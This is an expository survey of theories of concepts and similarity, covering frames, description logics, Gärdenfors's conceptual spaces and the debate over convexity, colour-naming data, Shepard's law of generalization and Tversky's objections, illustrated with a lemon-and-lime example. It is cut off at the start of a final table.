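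The reasoner's basic task is to find subsumption. Concept *D* subsumes concept *C* if every *C* must also be a *D*. More exactly, *D* subsumes *C* if and only if *C*ᴵ ⊆ *D*ᴵ for every interpretation *I* that makes all the statements true, where *C*ᴵ and *D*ᴵ are the sets of things that fall under *C* and *D* in *I*. Many reasoners check this by looking for a counterexample. A counterexample to the claim that SourCitrus subsumes Lemon would be a lemon that is not a SourCitrus. But every lemon is a citrus fruit with a sour taste, and so is a SourCitrus by definition. The counterexample is therefore contradictory, and SourCitrus subsumes Lemon.

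Classification means working out these relations for all the named concepts and arranging the concepts in a hierarchy. Here the reasoner places SourCitrus between Citrus and Lemon, although no one stated that ordering explicitly. It can also detect a concept that nothing could satisfy, which is usually the result of a mistake.

Petersen defines a similar relation on graphs. One frame subsumes another if we can match each node of the first to a node of the second so that the central nodes match, every arc and required difference is preserved, and every type stays the same or becomes more specific. A frame for lollipops with long sticks therefore subsumes the detailed frame with the red body and the shared factory.

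Classification in this sense arranges concepts, but is much less useful for identifying a particular fruit. Given a sour citrus fruit, the reasoner cannot conclude that it is a lemon, because the statement that lemons are sour citrus fruits does not imply that every sour citrus fruit is a lemon. To draw that conclusion, we would have to define *lemon* by necessary and sufficient conditions, which brings back the main difficulty of the classical view.

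Guarino argues in *Concepts, attributes, and binary relations* that description logics also lost an important property of frames, whose links are supposed to belong together and form a coherent description. Description logics link concepts through "roles", which can be any relation between two things, so HEIGHT and HIT have the same status again. A designer can declare that a role has at most one value, but this is only a partial remedy. Everyone has at most one most recent assailant, yet we would hardly include MOST RECENT ASSAILANT in the frame for *person*.

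### Frames and first-order logic

In *The Logic of Frames* (1979), the computer scientist Patrick Hayes argued that frames were mostly a new notation for parts of first-order logic, the standard logic of predicates, functions, "all" and "some". The citrus frame is easy to translate:

∀*x* (lemon(*x*) → citrus(*x*) ∧ taste(flesh(*x*)) = sour)

∀*x* (lemon(*x*) ∧ ripeness(*x*) = unripe → colour(peel(*x*)) = green)

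Each attribute has become a function and each constraint an "if … then" statement. Description logics largely support Hayes's view, since most are fragments of first-order logic. Their designers chose fragments small enough for a reasoner to decide every question of subsumption, which no program can do for first-order logic as a whole.

Defaults are harder to translate into first-order logic, as Hayes recognized. If we write "all lemons are yellow", a green lemon produces a contradiction, but if we leave the statement out, we can't conclude that a lemon inside a paper bag is probably yellow. Someone who looks in the bag and finds a green lemon drops that conclusion, whereas in first-order logic a new premise never removes a conclusion. Other logics do allow conclusions to be withdrawn. Raymond Reiter published one with default rules in 1980, and others followed.

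Defenders of frames can also argue that translating a frame into logic may preserve everything it implies but lose the arrangement that makes the information quick to find. In Minsky's cube example, the program recovers an earlier view by switching frames instead of working it out again. Minsky also thought that traditional logic was poorly suited to representing approximate solutions, which he considered vital to realistic reasoning.

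A more modest advantage, which Petersen mentions, is that a frame can gain an attribute without changing the others, because its values are labeled. A logical predicate has a fixed number of places in a fixed order, so adding ripeness to lemon(yellow, sour, medium) would require changing the predicate.

Hayes's objection is strong against the claim that frames can express facts that logic cannot. It is weaker against the psychological claim that people retrieve and update knowledge in frame-sized units, because two notations with the same implications can still differ in speed and in the errors they make likely. But a psychologist who makes this claim has to specify how people retrieve and update frames, which was the least developed part of Minsky's account.

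### The screamer

The clearest historical example of a constraint at work comes from the study of birds. Zenker describes an analysis that the philosopher Xiang Chen published in 2002. In the seventeenth century, the naturalist John Ray divided birds into water birds and land birds by their beaks and feet. Two attributes with two values each allow four combinations, but Ray's taxonomy had room for only two:

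| | Round beak | Pointed beak |
|---|---|---|
| **Webbed feet** | Water bird | Excluded |
| **Clawed feet** | Excluded | Land bird |

Chen traces the constraint between beak and foot to the birds' way of life. Webbed feet and round beaks suit life on the water, where claws and a pointed beak would be a hindrance. In the late eighteenth century, ornithologists learned of the screamer, a South American bird with webbed feet like a duck's and a pointed beak like a chicken's, and did not know how to classify it. They eventually revised the frame for *bird*, and Carl Sundevall's later taxonomy dropped the constraint and grouped screamers with herons and storks.

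A feature list would also have left the screamer unclassified, since it has one of the two features of a water bird and one of the two features of a land bird. But a plain list allows "webbed feet" and "pointed beak" to occur together, so it gives no reason to find the bird strange. The frame shows that the screamer violates the assumption that these two features don't occur together.

Chen used such cases to argue against Thomas Kuhn's view that scientists on either side of a major change may lack a common measure for their theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* describes a taxonomic version of this problem, in which two classifications cut across each other, so the terms of one have no translation in the other. Chen argued that ornithologists could still compare rival taxonomies rationally if the attributes were compatible. Ornithologists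 moved from Sundevall's system to Hans Gadow's in 1893, and both systems relied on parts of the body. The two systems still have fairly little in common, since Chen's partial frames for them have five attributes each and share only one.

Other critics doubted that frames explained anything about these episodes. In a 2008 review that Zenker quotes, the philosopher Kyle Stanford wrote that redescribing Kuhn's ideas in terms of frames felt like "an extended translation exercise". Kuhn had already described an anomaly as something existing concepts do not allow for. Calling it a violated constraint does little to explain why the constraint was there or how scientists would respond. Paul Thagard, a philosopher who builds computer models of scientific reasoning, complained in 2009 that the account of concepts behind this work was "at best incomplete and at worst seriously inaccurate". He preferred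 representations that draw on several senses.

Zenker replies that communication may break down for reasons other than concepts, such as scientists' investment in a research programme or their difficulty in switching between views. This is plausible, but Zenker thereby concedes most of Stanford's point. Faced with the screamer, ornithologists could have created a third group, stopped using beaks to classify birds, or treated the screamer as a lone exception. The frame shows that something had to change, but it is compatible with all three options. To explain the choice, a theory would have to specify which constraints people give up first, and Chen's frames do not rank them.

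By then Barsalou (1999) had himself raised a similar complaint in *Perceptual symbol systems*. He counted frames and feature lists among the "amodal" formats, whose symbols do not resemble the perceptions that gave rise to them. He objected that such theories can explain almost any finding afterwards but seldom predict one, and that nobody had shown how the brain turns perceptions into amodal symbols. He kept frames but rejected the arbitrary symbols that theorists had been putting in the slots. In his new theory, people organize memories of what they have seen, heard and felt around a frame, and use them to simulate things that are absent.

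Arbitrary symbols are a particular problem for judgements of similarity. Barsalou observed that amodal symbols for blue and green need be no more alike than those for blue and red. Zenker notes that frames, like feature lists, also leave the values of SIZE unordered. We avoided this problem when comparing the citrus frames only because we put numbers in the slots and subtracted them. More generally, a theorist can let an attribute's values form an ordered scale, which would also allow constraints such as "the older a stamp is, the more valuable it is". The distances between fruits would then come from the scales, and the frame would supply the labels and constraints.

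## Conceptual spaces

A frame whose attributes have ordered scales is close to a conceptual space, in which points represent things and the distance between two points represents how different those things seem. Gärdenfors has developed the model since 1990. Its most disputed claim is that the concepts people naturally form are convex regions of the space, so any point between two points that represent lemons also represents a lemon.

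### Quality dimensions and domains

A quality dimension is an ordered or metric scale on which someone can compare things, such as temperature, weight or pitch. Dimensions have different shapes. Weight starts at zero and has no upper limit, so it is a half-line, whereas time extends in both directions from the present. Some dimensions only divide things into classes, but Gärdenfors finds some geometric structure in these too. For example, we can measure the distance between two species by the path between them on a family tree, where whales are closer to rats than to fish.

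When the model describes a mind, its dimensions are those of experience, which may not match those of physics. Physical light can vary separately at every wavelength, but colour as people see it has only three dimensions, as Jäger (2010) notes in *The semantics of color terms*. Pitch can also differ from the physical sound, since listeners still hear the pitch of a complex tone's lowest frequency after that frequency has been filtered out.

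Two dimensions are integral if giving a thing a value on one requires giving it a value on the other. Hue (such as red or yellow), saturation (how vivid a colour is) and brightness are integral, because anyone who sees a shade of red also sees how vivid and bright it is. Dimensions that are not integral are separable, like the hue and size of a fruit. A quality domain is a set of integral dimensions that are separable from all others. Colour is therefore a domain with three dimensions, and size could be a domain with one.

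The colour domain is shaped like a spindle. Hue is circular, running from red through yellow, green and blue to purple and back to red. Saturation is linear, from grey at the centre of the circle to vivid colours at its edge, and brightness runs from black to white along an axis through the centre. The domain tapers at both ends because very dark and very light colours cannot be as vivid as those in the middle. The "greenness" scale for our citrus fruits simplifies this considerably, since a ripening lemon's colour moves along an arc of the hue circle.

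### Distance and betweenness

To calculate distances from coordinates, we need a metric. Most geometric models of similarity use one from the Minkowski family:

*d*(*x*, *y*) = (|*x*₁ − *y*₁|ᵖ + |*x*₂ − *y*₂|ᵖ + … + |*x*ₙ − *y*ₙ|ᵖ)¹ᐟᵖ

Setting *p* = 1 gives city-block distance, which adds up the differences on each dimension, like a walk through a grid of streets. Setting *p* = 2 gives Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between two points. Euclidean distance usually fits people's similarity judgements better for integral dimensions, and city-block distance for separable ones. Psychologists also use this fit as one criterion for deciding which dimensions are integral. Both distances are symmetric, so a lime is as far from a lemon as the lemon is from the lime, although Tversky argued that people's similarity judgements are not always symmetric.

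A point *z* lies between *x* and *y* if going from *x* to *y* through *z* is no longer than going directly, that is, if *d*(*x*, *z*) + *d*(*z*, *y*) = *d*(*x*, *y*). For Euclidean distance, these points form the straight segment from *x* to *y*. For city-block distance, they fill a box with *x* and *y* at opposite corners, because every route that never doubles back is equally short. A region is convex if it contains everything between any two of its points. In a Euclidean colour space, the straight line from a vivid red to a vivid green passes close to grey. A word that covered both, but none of the dull colours on that line, would not name a convex region.

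### Properties and concepts

Gärdenfors's *Conceptual Spaces as a Basis for Semantic Modelling* distinguishes properties from concepts. A property is a convex region in a single domain, such as "green" in colour or "sour" in taste. A concept consists of convex regions in several domains, with a weight for each domain and information about how the regions are correlated. Adjectives typically express properties and nouns express concepts. This use of "concept" is narrower than the usual one, under which "green" is also a concept.

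*Lemon* would have a region in the taste domain around "sour", a region in the colour domain running from green to yellow, and others for size and shape. The weights, which psychologists often call salience weights, determine how much each domain counts when someone compares a fruit with a lemon. One correlation is that green lemons tend to be unripe. A prototype does not need a value in every domain. The prototypical bird, for example, has a general shape but probably no particular age.

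### Between symbols and neural networks

Gärdenfors places conceptual spaces between two better-known kinds of representation, symbolic systems and neural networks. Symbolic systems, including most frame languages, manipulate expressions according to rules, while neural networks associate large numbers of simple units with one another. He considers the symbolic level too coarse for many purposes, because it has no natural place for similarity, and the network level too fine. He sees the three levels as complementary descriptions of cognition at different scales.

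He illustrates what the middle level adds with a stack of blocks. A symbolic program stores the facts that block a is on b, b is on c, and c is on d. To work out whether a is above d, it has to chain these facts, and the work grows with the square of the number of blocks. If the program also has a vertical dimension to guide the search, the work grows only in proportion to the number of blocks.

### Why nearest prototypes give convex cells

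Suppose each category has a prototype and a person assigns everything to the category whose prototype is nearest. This divides the space into cells, one around each prototype, in a pattern called a Voronoi tessellation. If the distance is Euclidean, every cell is convex.

To see why, let **p** be the prototypical lemon and **q** the prototypical lime. A fruit **x** is at least as close to the lemon if

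|**x** − **p**|² ≤ |**x** − **q**|²

Multiplying out both sides produces |**x**|² on the left and on the right, so it cancels and leaves

2(**q** − **p**) · **x** ≤ |**q**|² − |**p**|²

This inequality is linear in **x**, so the boundary between lemon and lime is flat. With the ratings from our table, it works out as

6 × greenness + sourness − size ≤ 34

for a lemon. Two points on the same side of a flat boundary have the whole segment between them on that side too. A fruit belongs to the lemon cell if it is on the lemon's side of the boundary with the lime, and likewise for the orange and any other prototype. If two fruits meet all of these conditions, so does everything between them.

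The layout of the cells can also indicate how strongly categories contrast. The mathematician Jean Petitot used cells to model the consonants /b/, /d/, /g/, /p/, /t/ and /k/ on two dimensions, voicing and the place where the speaker blocks the air. In his diagram the cells for /p/ and /d/ touch but those for /b/ and /t/ do not, and he concluded from this that /b/ and /t/ contrast more strongly than /p/ and /d/.

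The proof works because |**x**|² cancels, which does not happen with city-block distance. We can see the result by comparing fruits with the lemon and the lime on greenness and sourness alone:

| Fruit | Greenness | Sourness | Distance to lemon | Distance to lime | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.2 | 8 | 3.2 | 3.8 | Lemon |
| B | 4.4 | 10 | 4.4 | 4.6 | Lemon |
| Halfway between A and B | 4.8 | 9 | 3.8 | 3.2 | Lime |

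A and B both count as lemons, but the fruit halfway between them counts as a lime. The lemon cell is therefore not convex.

### The unripe lemon as a point

Greenness, sourness and size belong to separate domains, so city-block distance is the natural choice for comparing our fruits. With a weight *w* for each dimension, the distance between fruits *x* and *y* is

*d*(*x*, *y*) = *w*₁|difference in greenness| + *w*₂|difference in sourness| + *w*₃|difference in size|

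| Prototype | Distance from the unripe lemon, equal weights of 1 | Distance with greenness weighted 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 5 | 1.25 |
| Lime | 3 | 2.25 |
| Orange | 13 | 8.5 |

With equal weights, the model classifies the unripe lemon as a lime. When greenness counts for a quarter as much, the model correctly classifies the fruit as a lemon. The classification changes when greenness has a weight of 0.5, where the fruit is equally distant from the lemon and the lime.

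In Gärdenfors's theory the weights depend on context. Someone choosing a garnish might care mostly about colour, while someone making lemonade would care more about sourness. Experience could also set the weights. In our invented ratings, a lemon's colour changes more than its taste or size as it ripens, so a greengrocer who has watched this happen has a reason to trust colour less. Psychologists can estimate weights by finding the ones that best reproduce people's similarity judgements.

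This flexibility helps to explain why similarity changes with purpose, but it also makes the model hard to refute. We chose 0.25 after seeing which answer we wanted, and any positive weight below 0.5 would have produced it. The low weight also misclassifies some limes. With equal weights, a rather large, mild lime rated 8 for greenness, 8 for sourness and 5 for size is classified correctly, at a distance of 2 from the lime and 6 from the lemon. With greenness weighted at 0.25, it is still 2 from the lime but only 1.5 from the lemon, so it is classified as a lemon. The frame for *lemon* partly avoided this problem because its constraint allowed for greenness only in unripe fruit, whereas a low weight discounts greenness in every fruit. A fairer test would estimate the weights from one set of judgements and use them to predict another.

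### Why concepts might be convex

Gärdenfors states the convexity claim as a criterion: "A natural concept is a convex region of a conceptual space." He regards convexity as necessary for a natural concept but perhaps not sufficient. Several arguments give us reason to expect natural concepts to be convex.

One argument for convexity appeals to prototypes. If people store prototypes and sort things by Euclidean distance, convex regions follow, as the proof above shows. Conversely, a convex region has more and less central points, so we would expect its members to differ in typicality. In *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, Hernández-Conde (2017) objects that typicality supports only the weaker condition that regions are star-shaped. A region is star-shaped if it has a central point such that everything between that point and any member also belongs to the region. A five-pointed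 star is star-shaped but not convex, because a line between two adjacent tips leaves the star. Similarly, any fruit between a lemon and the lemon prototype should also be a lemon, but it does not follow that everything between two unusual lemons is a lemon.

Another argument is that convex concepts are easier to learn. Someone who has seen two lemons can assume that everything between them in the space is a lemon too, and so can learn from few examples. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2020), in *Ease of learning explains semantic universals*, trained simple neural networks to name colours according to artificial naming systems. The networks tended to learn more convex systems more accurately. This is good evidence about one kind of learner, but simple networks may learn smooth, compact categories more easily for reasons that do not apply to people. Hernández-Conde adds that much of the reduction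 in memory use comes from storing prototypes. A person who used prototypes with a non-Euclidean metric would need just as little memory, but their concepts would not be convex.

Convexity might also arise from communication. Jäger (2007), in *The evolution of convex categories*, modelled how ways of using words spread through a population. A two-player game illustrates the idea. A speaker sees a colour and chooses one of a few words, the listener guesses a colour from the word, and both do better the closer the guess is. If the listener guesses one fixed shade for each word, the speaker does best by choosing the word whose shade is closest to the target. This strategy divides the colours into convex Voronoi cells. Explaining convex categories therefore does not require a separate assumption about how minds store concepts.

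Hernández-Conde considers Jäger's model circular as evidence for convexity because it assumes Euclidean distance. That criticism is fair when the model is used to show that people's concepts are convex. But the model still gives a reason to expect words to pick out convex regions in any domain where independent measurements favour a Euclidean metric, and colour is the obvious domain to examine.

### The World Color Survey

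In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay reported strong similarities in how languages divide up colour, based on speakers of 20 languages who lived around San Francisco Bay. Critics objected to the method, and in 1976 Kay and colleagues began the much larger World Color Survey. Kay and Cook report in *World Color Survey* that the project collected data from an average of 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages. The researchers showed each speaker 330 coloured chips, one at a time in random order, and asked for the basic colour term in the speaker's language. The chips covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus ten shades from black to white.

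Jäger used these data to test whether colour terms name convex regions. Individual answers were very noisy, so he first applied principal component analysis, which summarizes many variables by a few combinations of them. Fifteen components preserved 91.6% of the variation in how speakers used their terms. He rebuilt each speaker's categories from these components and assigned every chip to the term that fitted it best. Neither the component analysis nor the assignment of chips to terms used the chips' positions in colour space.

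He then placed the chips in L\*a\*b\* space, which has axes for black to white, red to green and blue to yellow, and in which distances are meant to match perceived differences. For each pair of categories, he used an algorithm called a support vector machine to find a flat boundary that separated them with few errors. The region on a category's side of all its boundaries is convex, for the same reason that Voronoi cells are. On average, these regions classified 93.7% of the chips correctly, and the result depended little on the number of components.

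Jäger's summaries differ slightly in how strongly they state the result. The abstract of *Natural color categories are convex sets* (2009) presents the data as support for convexity in all the world's languages, while *Colors, features and power laws*, a summary of a talk, describes the regions as convex "with a good approximation". The second description fits the figures better. The smoothing also draws on patterns shared across languages, so it may have removed some real irregularities along with the noise. Apart from the greys, the chips come from the surface of the colour solid, so the survey provides little evidence about the duller colours inside it. A term that covered vivid and grey shades but not those in between could go undetected.

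Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, asked how much convexity explains about colour terms. For each category, they measured what share of its convex hull (the smallest convex region containing it) the category fills. A share of 1 is consistent with perfect convexity. They then averaged these shares across each language's categories, giving larger categories more weight. The languages in the survey scored highly, and so did naming systems that nobody uses, which Imel and Zaslavsky created by shifting each language's colour terms around the hue circle in 39 steps.

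A convexity score is a poor guide to whether a colour-naming system is real. Only 13% of the real systems were more convex than all of their shifted versions, whereas 93% were more efficient than all of theirs. A system is efficient if listeners can recover the intended colour about as accurately as any equally complex system would allow. When Imel and Zaslavsky trained a statistical classifier to tell real systems from shifted ones, leaving out efficiency worsened the fit about 170 times as much as leaving out convexity. They also generated 971,525 perfectly convex systems, many of which were highly inefficient.

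Gärdenfors can accept most of this, because he claims only that convexity is necessary, and a convex system that nobody uses is consistent with that claim. But the results weaken convexity as an explanation of why people have the colour terms they have. Efficient systems in the model were mostly convex, so languages could have become convex by becoming efficient.

Imel and Zaslavsky also prove that an efficient system need not be convex. Suppose a speaker only needs to tell a friend to go "straight", whether forwards or backwards, or to "turn", whether left or right. On a circle of directions, forwards and backwards are opposite each other, with left or right between them, so neither word names a convex region. But the speaker in their proof represents opposite directions identically, so a defender of convexity could say that each opposite pair should be a single point in her conceptual space.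 In that space, both words name convex regions.

Their examples from real languages raise a similar question. In Northern Paiute, a language of the western United States, grandparents and grandchildren use the same terms for each other. Each term covers two places in a family tree but not the parents between them, which makes it a good counterexample to convexity if the family tree is the right space. But if people think of kin mainly by how many generations away they are, grandparents and grandchildren are equally distant, and the terms may be convex.

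### Metrics, apples and swans

Euclidean distance may only be an approximation, even within colour and other integral domains. Hernández-Conde cites 1972 experiments by Handel and Imai in which the best value of *p* for integral dimensions was 1.7. Under that metric, sorting by the nearest prototype can give cells with slightly bent boundaries, and some of these cells are not convex. The effect is smaller than with city-block distance, and a survey of a few hundred colour chips might easily miss it.

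His next objection concerns how familiar a concept is. Someone who has seen hundreds of dogs but only a few foxes may take an unusual fox for a dog. Hernández-Conde suggests modelling this by multiplying the distance to each prototype by 1 + 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of examples the person has seen. If the person has seen only one fox, the distance to *fox* doubles, while the distance to *dog* hardly changes after hundreds of dogs. On a plane with only these two categories, the foxes would occupy a disc and the dogs everything around it, so the dog region would have a hole even though the underlying metric is Euclidean.

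Salience weights do not have this effect, because giving colour a lower weight shrinks one axis equally for every category and straight lines remain straight. The problem arises when each category has its own measure of distance.

Gärdenfors replied in *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces* that these arguments show only that concepts might not be convex. He offered convexity as an empirical prediction, which should be able to turn out false. He also denied being committed to Voronoi cells. "Long" and "heavy", for example, have no prototypes but still name convex regions of their dimensions. He knew of no psychological data supporting Hernández-Conde's weighting by the number of examples.

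This answers the charge that convexity lacks a proof, but it leaves the harder question of what evidence could count against convexity, which comes up in their exchange about apples. Hernández-Conde observed that an apple has a dent at the stalk, so its outline is not convex. Gärdenfors replied that this confuses physical space with the space of shapes. He predicts that any shape between the shapes of two apples is also an apple shape. He is right about the confusion, but he admits that nobody can test the prediction directly until someone specifies the structure of the shape domain.

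They also disagreed about swans, which are either black or white. Hernández-Conde took this as a gap in the concept's colour region. Gärdenfors answered that colour does not determine what counts as a swan, so the region for *swan* includes every colour. A yellow bird that was otherwise just like a swan would be a swan, and European explorers had similarly accepted the black birds they found in Australia as swans.

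That is plausible for swans, but the same reply could protect the claim from almost any counterexample, because a theorist who finds a gap in one domain can decide that the domain was irrelevant. To test the claim properly, experimenters would have to establish which domains matter before looking for gaps. Colour does seem to matter for lemons, for instance, since most people would hesitate to call a blue fruit a lemon.

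### Concepts that span several domains

The colour survey tested properties in a single domain, but most nouns name concepts that span several. The philosopher Corina Strößner argues in *Natural concepts in conceptual spaces* that Jäger's evolutionary argument works for properties such as colours but does not easily extend to a concept like *apple*. Even if such a concept has a convex region in every domain, the things it covers may not form a convex region in the combined space.

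*Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (Bechberger and Kühnberger, 2018) argues that convex regions cannot represent correlations between domains, and proposes star-shaped regions instead. Suppose we give lemons a ripeness rating from 0 to 10 as well as a greenness rating. An unripe lemon has ripeness 0 and greenness 7, while a ripe one has ripeness 10 and greenness 2. The two dimensions belong to different domains, so we use city-block distance, under which every point in the rectangle with these lemons at opposite corners counts as between them. A convex region containing both lemons must therefore also contain a lemon that is completely unripe but yellow (ripeness 0, greenness 2) and one that is fully ripe but still green (ripeness 10, greenness 7).

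Two overlapping boxes can keep it:

| Box | Ripeness | Greenness |
|---|---|---|
| Less ripe lemons | 0 to 6 | 4 to 8 |
| Riper lemons | 4 to 10 | 1 to 5 |

The boxes share a central area, with ripeness from 4 to 6 and greenness from 4 to 5. Every point between a point in this area and a point in either box lies in that box, so the two boxes together form a star-shaped region. This region includes both of the lemons and excludes the two odd combinations. Bechberger and Kühnberger also make the regions fuzzy, so that a thing can belong to a concept to some degree.

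A theorist could keep convexity by using Euclidean distance across domains. A narrow diagonal band from green and unripe to yellow and ripe would then be convex. But this would treat ripeness and colour as integral dimensions, which they are not on the usual definition, and it would not help if the correlation followed a curve. Requiring only that regions be star-shaped accommodates correlations more easily, but it makes a weaker prediction because it rules out fewer possible concepts.

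Strößner looks for other criteria of naturalness that suit concepts with several domains. One possible criterion is where actual things lie in the space. Actual animals, for example, form clusters in the space of possible animals, with few or none in between, and a concept that covers one cluster is useful because its members share many characteristics. A region drawn around a single cluster will often be roughly convex, which may partly explain why convexity seems plausible. On this approach, however, the distribution of actual things explains much of what Gärdenfors explained by the shape of the region.

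### Where the dimensions come from

Whether a region is convex depends on the choice of dimensions. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to things that are green until a certain date and blue afterwards, shows why this choice matters. In a space made from colour and time, grue things occupy two separate blocks, so Gärdenfors can dismiss the concept as unnatural. But someone could build a space with a scale on which grue things all lie together and green things are split. To exclude "grue", Gärdenfors needs a reason other than convexity to prefer the ordinary dimensions.

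He gives several sources for the dimensions people use. Some are innate or develop very early, such as those of colour and ordinary space. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that learning requires some such dimensions, because a learner to whom everything seemed equally similar could never form a habit. Children learn others. In the psychologist Jean Piaget's experiments, young children confused the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass until about the age of five, when they began to separate the two. Culture also contributes. Some societies, for example, think of time as a circle. Science adds dimensions by separating properties that the senses hardly distinguish, such as mass and weight.

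Psychologists can try to recover dimensions from behaviour by multidimensional scaling. They ask people how similar various pairs of things are, then look for an arrangement of points, in as few dimensions as possible, whose distances match the answers. The axes may not have an obvious meaning. Machine learning offers another method, but it also needs guidance. Tull, Shaikh and colleagues (2023), in *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts*, trained a model on computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes. The researchers chose the domains in advance and supplied labels for colour, size, shape and position. The model then learned to arrange the colours in the order of the spectrum.

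Gärdenfors acknowledged that psychologists had identified the geometry of almost no dimensions except perceptual ones, and that this was the main obstacle to applying the model. For a concept such as *democracy*, it is hard even to say what the dimensions are. Political scientists score countries on scales such as electoral fairness and press freedom, but these resemble the dimensions that scientists introduce, and ordinary speakers may use different ones.

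Suppose we represent the concept of democracy with two dimensions, the power of the courts to check the government and the power of parliament to do so. One democracy has strong courts and a weak parliament, and another has the reverse. If the concept is convex, then a country halfway between them, where both have moderate power, is also a democracy. Someone who thinks a democracy needs at least one strong check on its government would disagree. But if we replace the two dimensions with a single one, the strength of the strongest check, that person's concept becomes convex.

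## Similarity as shared features and as distance

Two things are similar in a conceptual space if they are close together, and on a feature list if they share many features and differ in few. These accounts make different predictions because distances obey rules, such as symmetry, that similarity based on features need not obey. Tversky (1977) argued in *Features of Similarity* that people's judgements break these rules, and defenders of geometric models have been responding to him ever since.

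### Distance and generalization

In *Perceptual separability and spatial models*, Hyman and Well used colours to test the usual pairing of Euclidean distance with integral dimensions and city-block distance with separable ones. To make some colours easy to analyse, they divided each card into two parts and varied a different dimension in each. The Euclidean rule suited judgements of single colour patches, while the city-block rule seemed to suit simple stimuli that varied on clearly distinct dimensions. Whether people treat two dimensions as integral may therefore depend partly on how an experimenter presents them.

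Most objects vary on both kinds of dimension. *The Problem of Combining Integral*, a Lund University report, found that it was generally better to calculate a distance within each group of dimensions and add the results than to apply one Minkowski formula to everything. For two fruits, that would mean

*d* = √(hue² + saturation² + brightness²) + size

where each term is the difference between the fruits on that dimension. This supports Gärdenfors's division of a space into domains. The exception was stimuli so alike that people confused them, for which a single formula seemed to fit best.

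Distance also has to predict behaviour. In *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, Shepard (1987) studied generalization, which happens when someone who has learned a response to one stimulus gives the same response to another. He proposed that its probability falls exponentially with distance:

*g*(*d*) = exp(−*kd*)

The constant *k* sets how steeply the probability falls with distance. If *k* is 0.2, the probability is 0.55 for the lime (at a city-block distance of 3 from our unripe lemon), 0.37 for the lemon (5) and 0.07 for the orange (13).

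Shepard plotted twelve sets of results from people and pigeons, and the exponential curve fitted them closely. His scaling method for calculating the distances assumed only that generalization falls as distance grows, not that the curve is exponential. With enough stimuli, the order of the distances nearly determines their sizes. Later researchers tested other species and less artificial materials. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* reports exponential curves for bees, both for their distance from a landmark and for its direction. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) tested the curve with natural images, using 390,819 generalization judgements by 2,406 people in the United States.

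Shepard also explained why the curve should be exponential. Suppose someone learns that one lemon contains an oil and wonders which other fruits contain it. They assume that the fruits with the oil fill some region of the space, which Shepard called a consequential region, but they don't know its size or position. In one dimension, the region is an interval of length *s*. If it contains the lemon, the chance that it also contains a fruit at distance *d* is 1 − *d*/*s*, or zero if *d* is greater than *s*.

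Now suppose that the lengths of such regions follow an exponential distribution with rate λ, so that short ones are more common. A long interval is more likely to contain any given fruit, so the intervals that contain the first fruit have lengths with density λ²*s* exp(−λ*s*). Averaging over them gives

*g*(*d*) = ∫ λ²*s* exp(−λ*s*)(1 − *d*/*s*) d*s* = exp(−λ*d*)

where the integral runs from *s* = *d* to infinity. Other plausible distributions of length give curves close to this one.

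The same reasoning explains the two metrics. If a region's extent on one dimension is independent of its extent on another, the probabilities multiply, and exp(−λ*d*₁) × exp(−λ*d*₂) = exp(−λ(*d*₁ + *d*₂)). Generalization then falls with city-block distance. If the extents tend to be large or small together, it falls approximately with Euclidean distance.

Shepard (1994), in *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world*, suggested that evolution had adapted minds to the general fact that objects of one basic kind usually form a connected region in the space of possible objects. Connectedness is a weaker condition than convexity, since an L-shaped region is connected but not convex.

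Features can also produce an exponential curve, so such a curve does not show that people store points in a space. *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning* describes a network that represents each stimulus by its features and by every pair of those features. Two stimuli that match on all three of their features share six of these cues (three single features and three pairs). Stimuli that match on two features share three cues, and those that match on one share only one. The overlap falls by at least half with each mismatch, roughly like an exponential curve.

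### Tversky's three objections

Any distance *d* has to satisfy three axioms:

- Minimality: *d*(*a*, *a*) = 0, and no distance is less than 0.
- Symmetry: *d*(*a*, *b*) = *d*(*b*, *a*).
- The triangle inequality: *d*(*a*, *b*) + *d*(*b*, *c*) ≥ *d*(*a*, *c*).

Minimality implies that everything is equally similar to itself. Tversky pointed out that when people judge whether two identical stimuli are the "same" or "different", the proportion who say "same" varies from one stimulus to another. In some recognition experiments, people identify a thing as something else more often than as itself. These results violate minimality only if confusion is a measure of similarity, and Tversky called the axiom only "somewhat problematic".

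Amos Tversky had much more evidence that similarity is not symmetric. He and Itamar Gati chose 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent than the other, and asked 69 Israeli students which order they preferred for each comparison. Sixty-six preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China", and three preferred the reverse. In every pair, most students put the less prominent country first.

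A preference for one wording could be just a habit of speech, so the researchers also asked two groups of 77 students to rate the similarity of each pair on a 20-point scale. One group rated how similar the USSR was to Poland, for instance, and the other how similar Poland was to the USSR. Averaged over all the pairs, ratings were significantly higher when the less prominent country came first. When other students rated how different the countries were, ratings were higher when the more prominent country came first, as expected.

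The asymmetry also appeared in tasks that did not involve describing anything. Tversky and Yoav Cohen showed 32 people pairs of block letters for about a millisecond each. One letter in each pair was a known standard. People mistook the other letter for the standard on 17.1% of trials when the standard contained it, as E contains F, and on 12.4% when the other letter contained the standard. Tversky found a similar pattern in Ernst Rothkopf's 1957 data on Morse code, in which 598 people judged whether two signals were the same. Among the 555 pairs of signals that differed in length, people said "same" more often when the shorter signal came first for 336 pairs, and when the longer came first for 181.

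These effects are consistent but modest. The Morse code difference, for example, averaged 3.3 percentage points. Tversky thought symmetry held in many contexts and was a useful approximation in others, and objected only to treating it as a universal principle.

Tversky's case against the triangle inequality began with an example adapted from William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are geographically close, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. The distance from Jamaica to Russia therefore seems greater than the other two combined. Tversky admitted that this did not refute the axiom, because ratings show which pair is more similar but not how far apart the members of each pair are.

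Tversky and Gati, in *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, found a way round this in 1982. The idea can be illustrated with four fruits:

| Fruit | Greenness | Sourness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 8 |
| Q | 8 | 8 |
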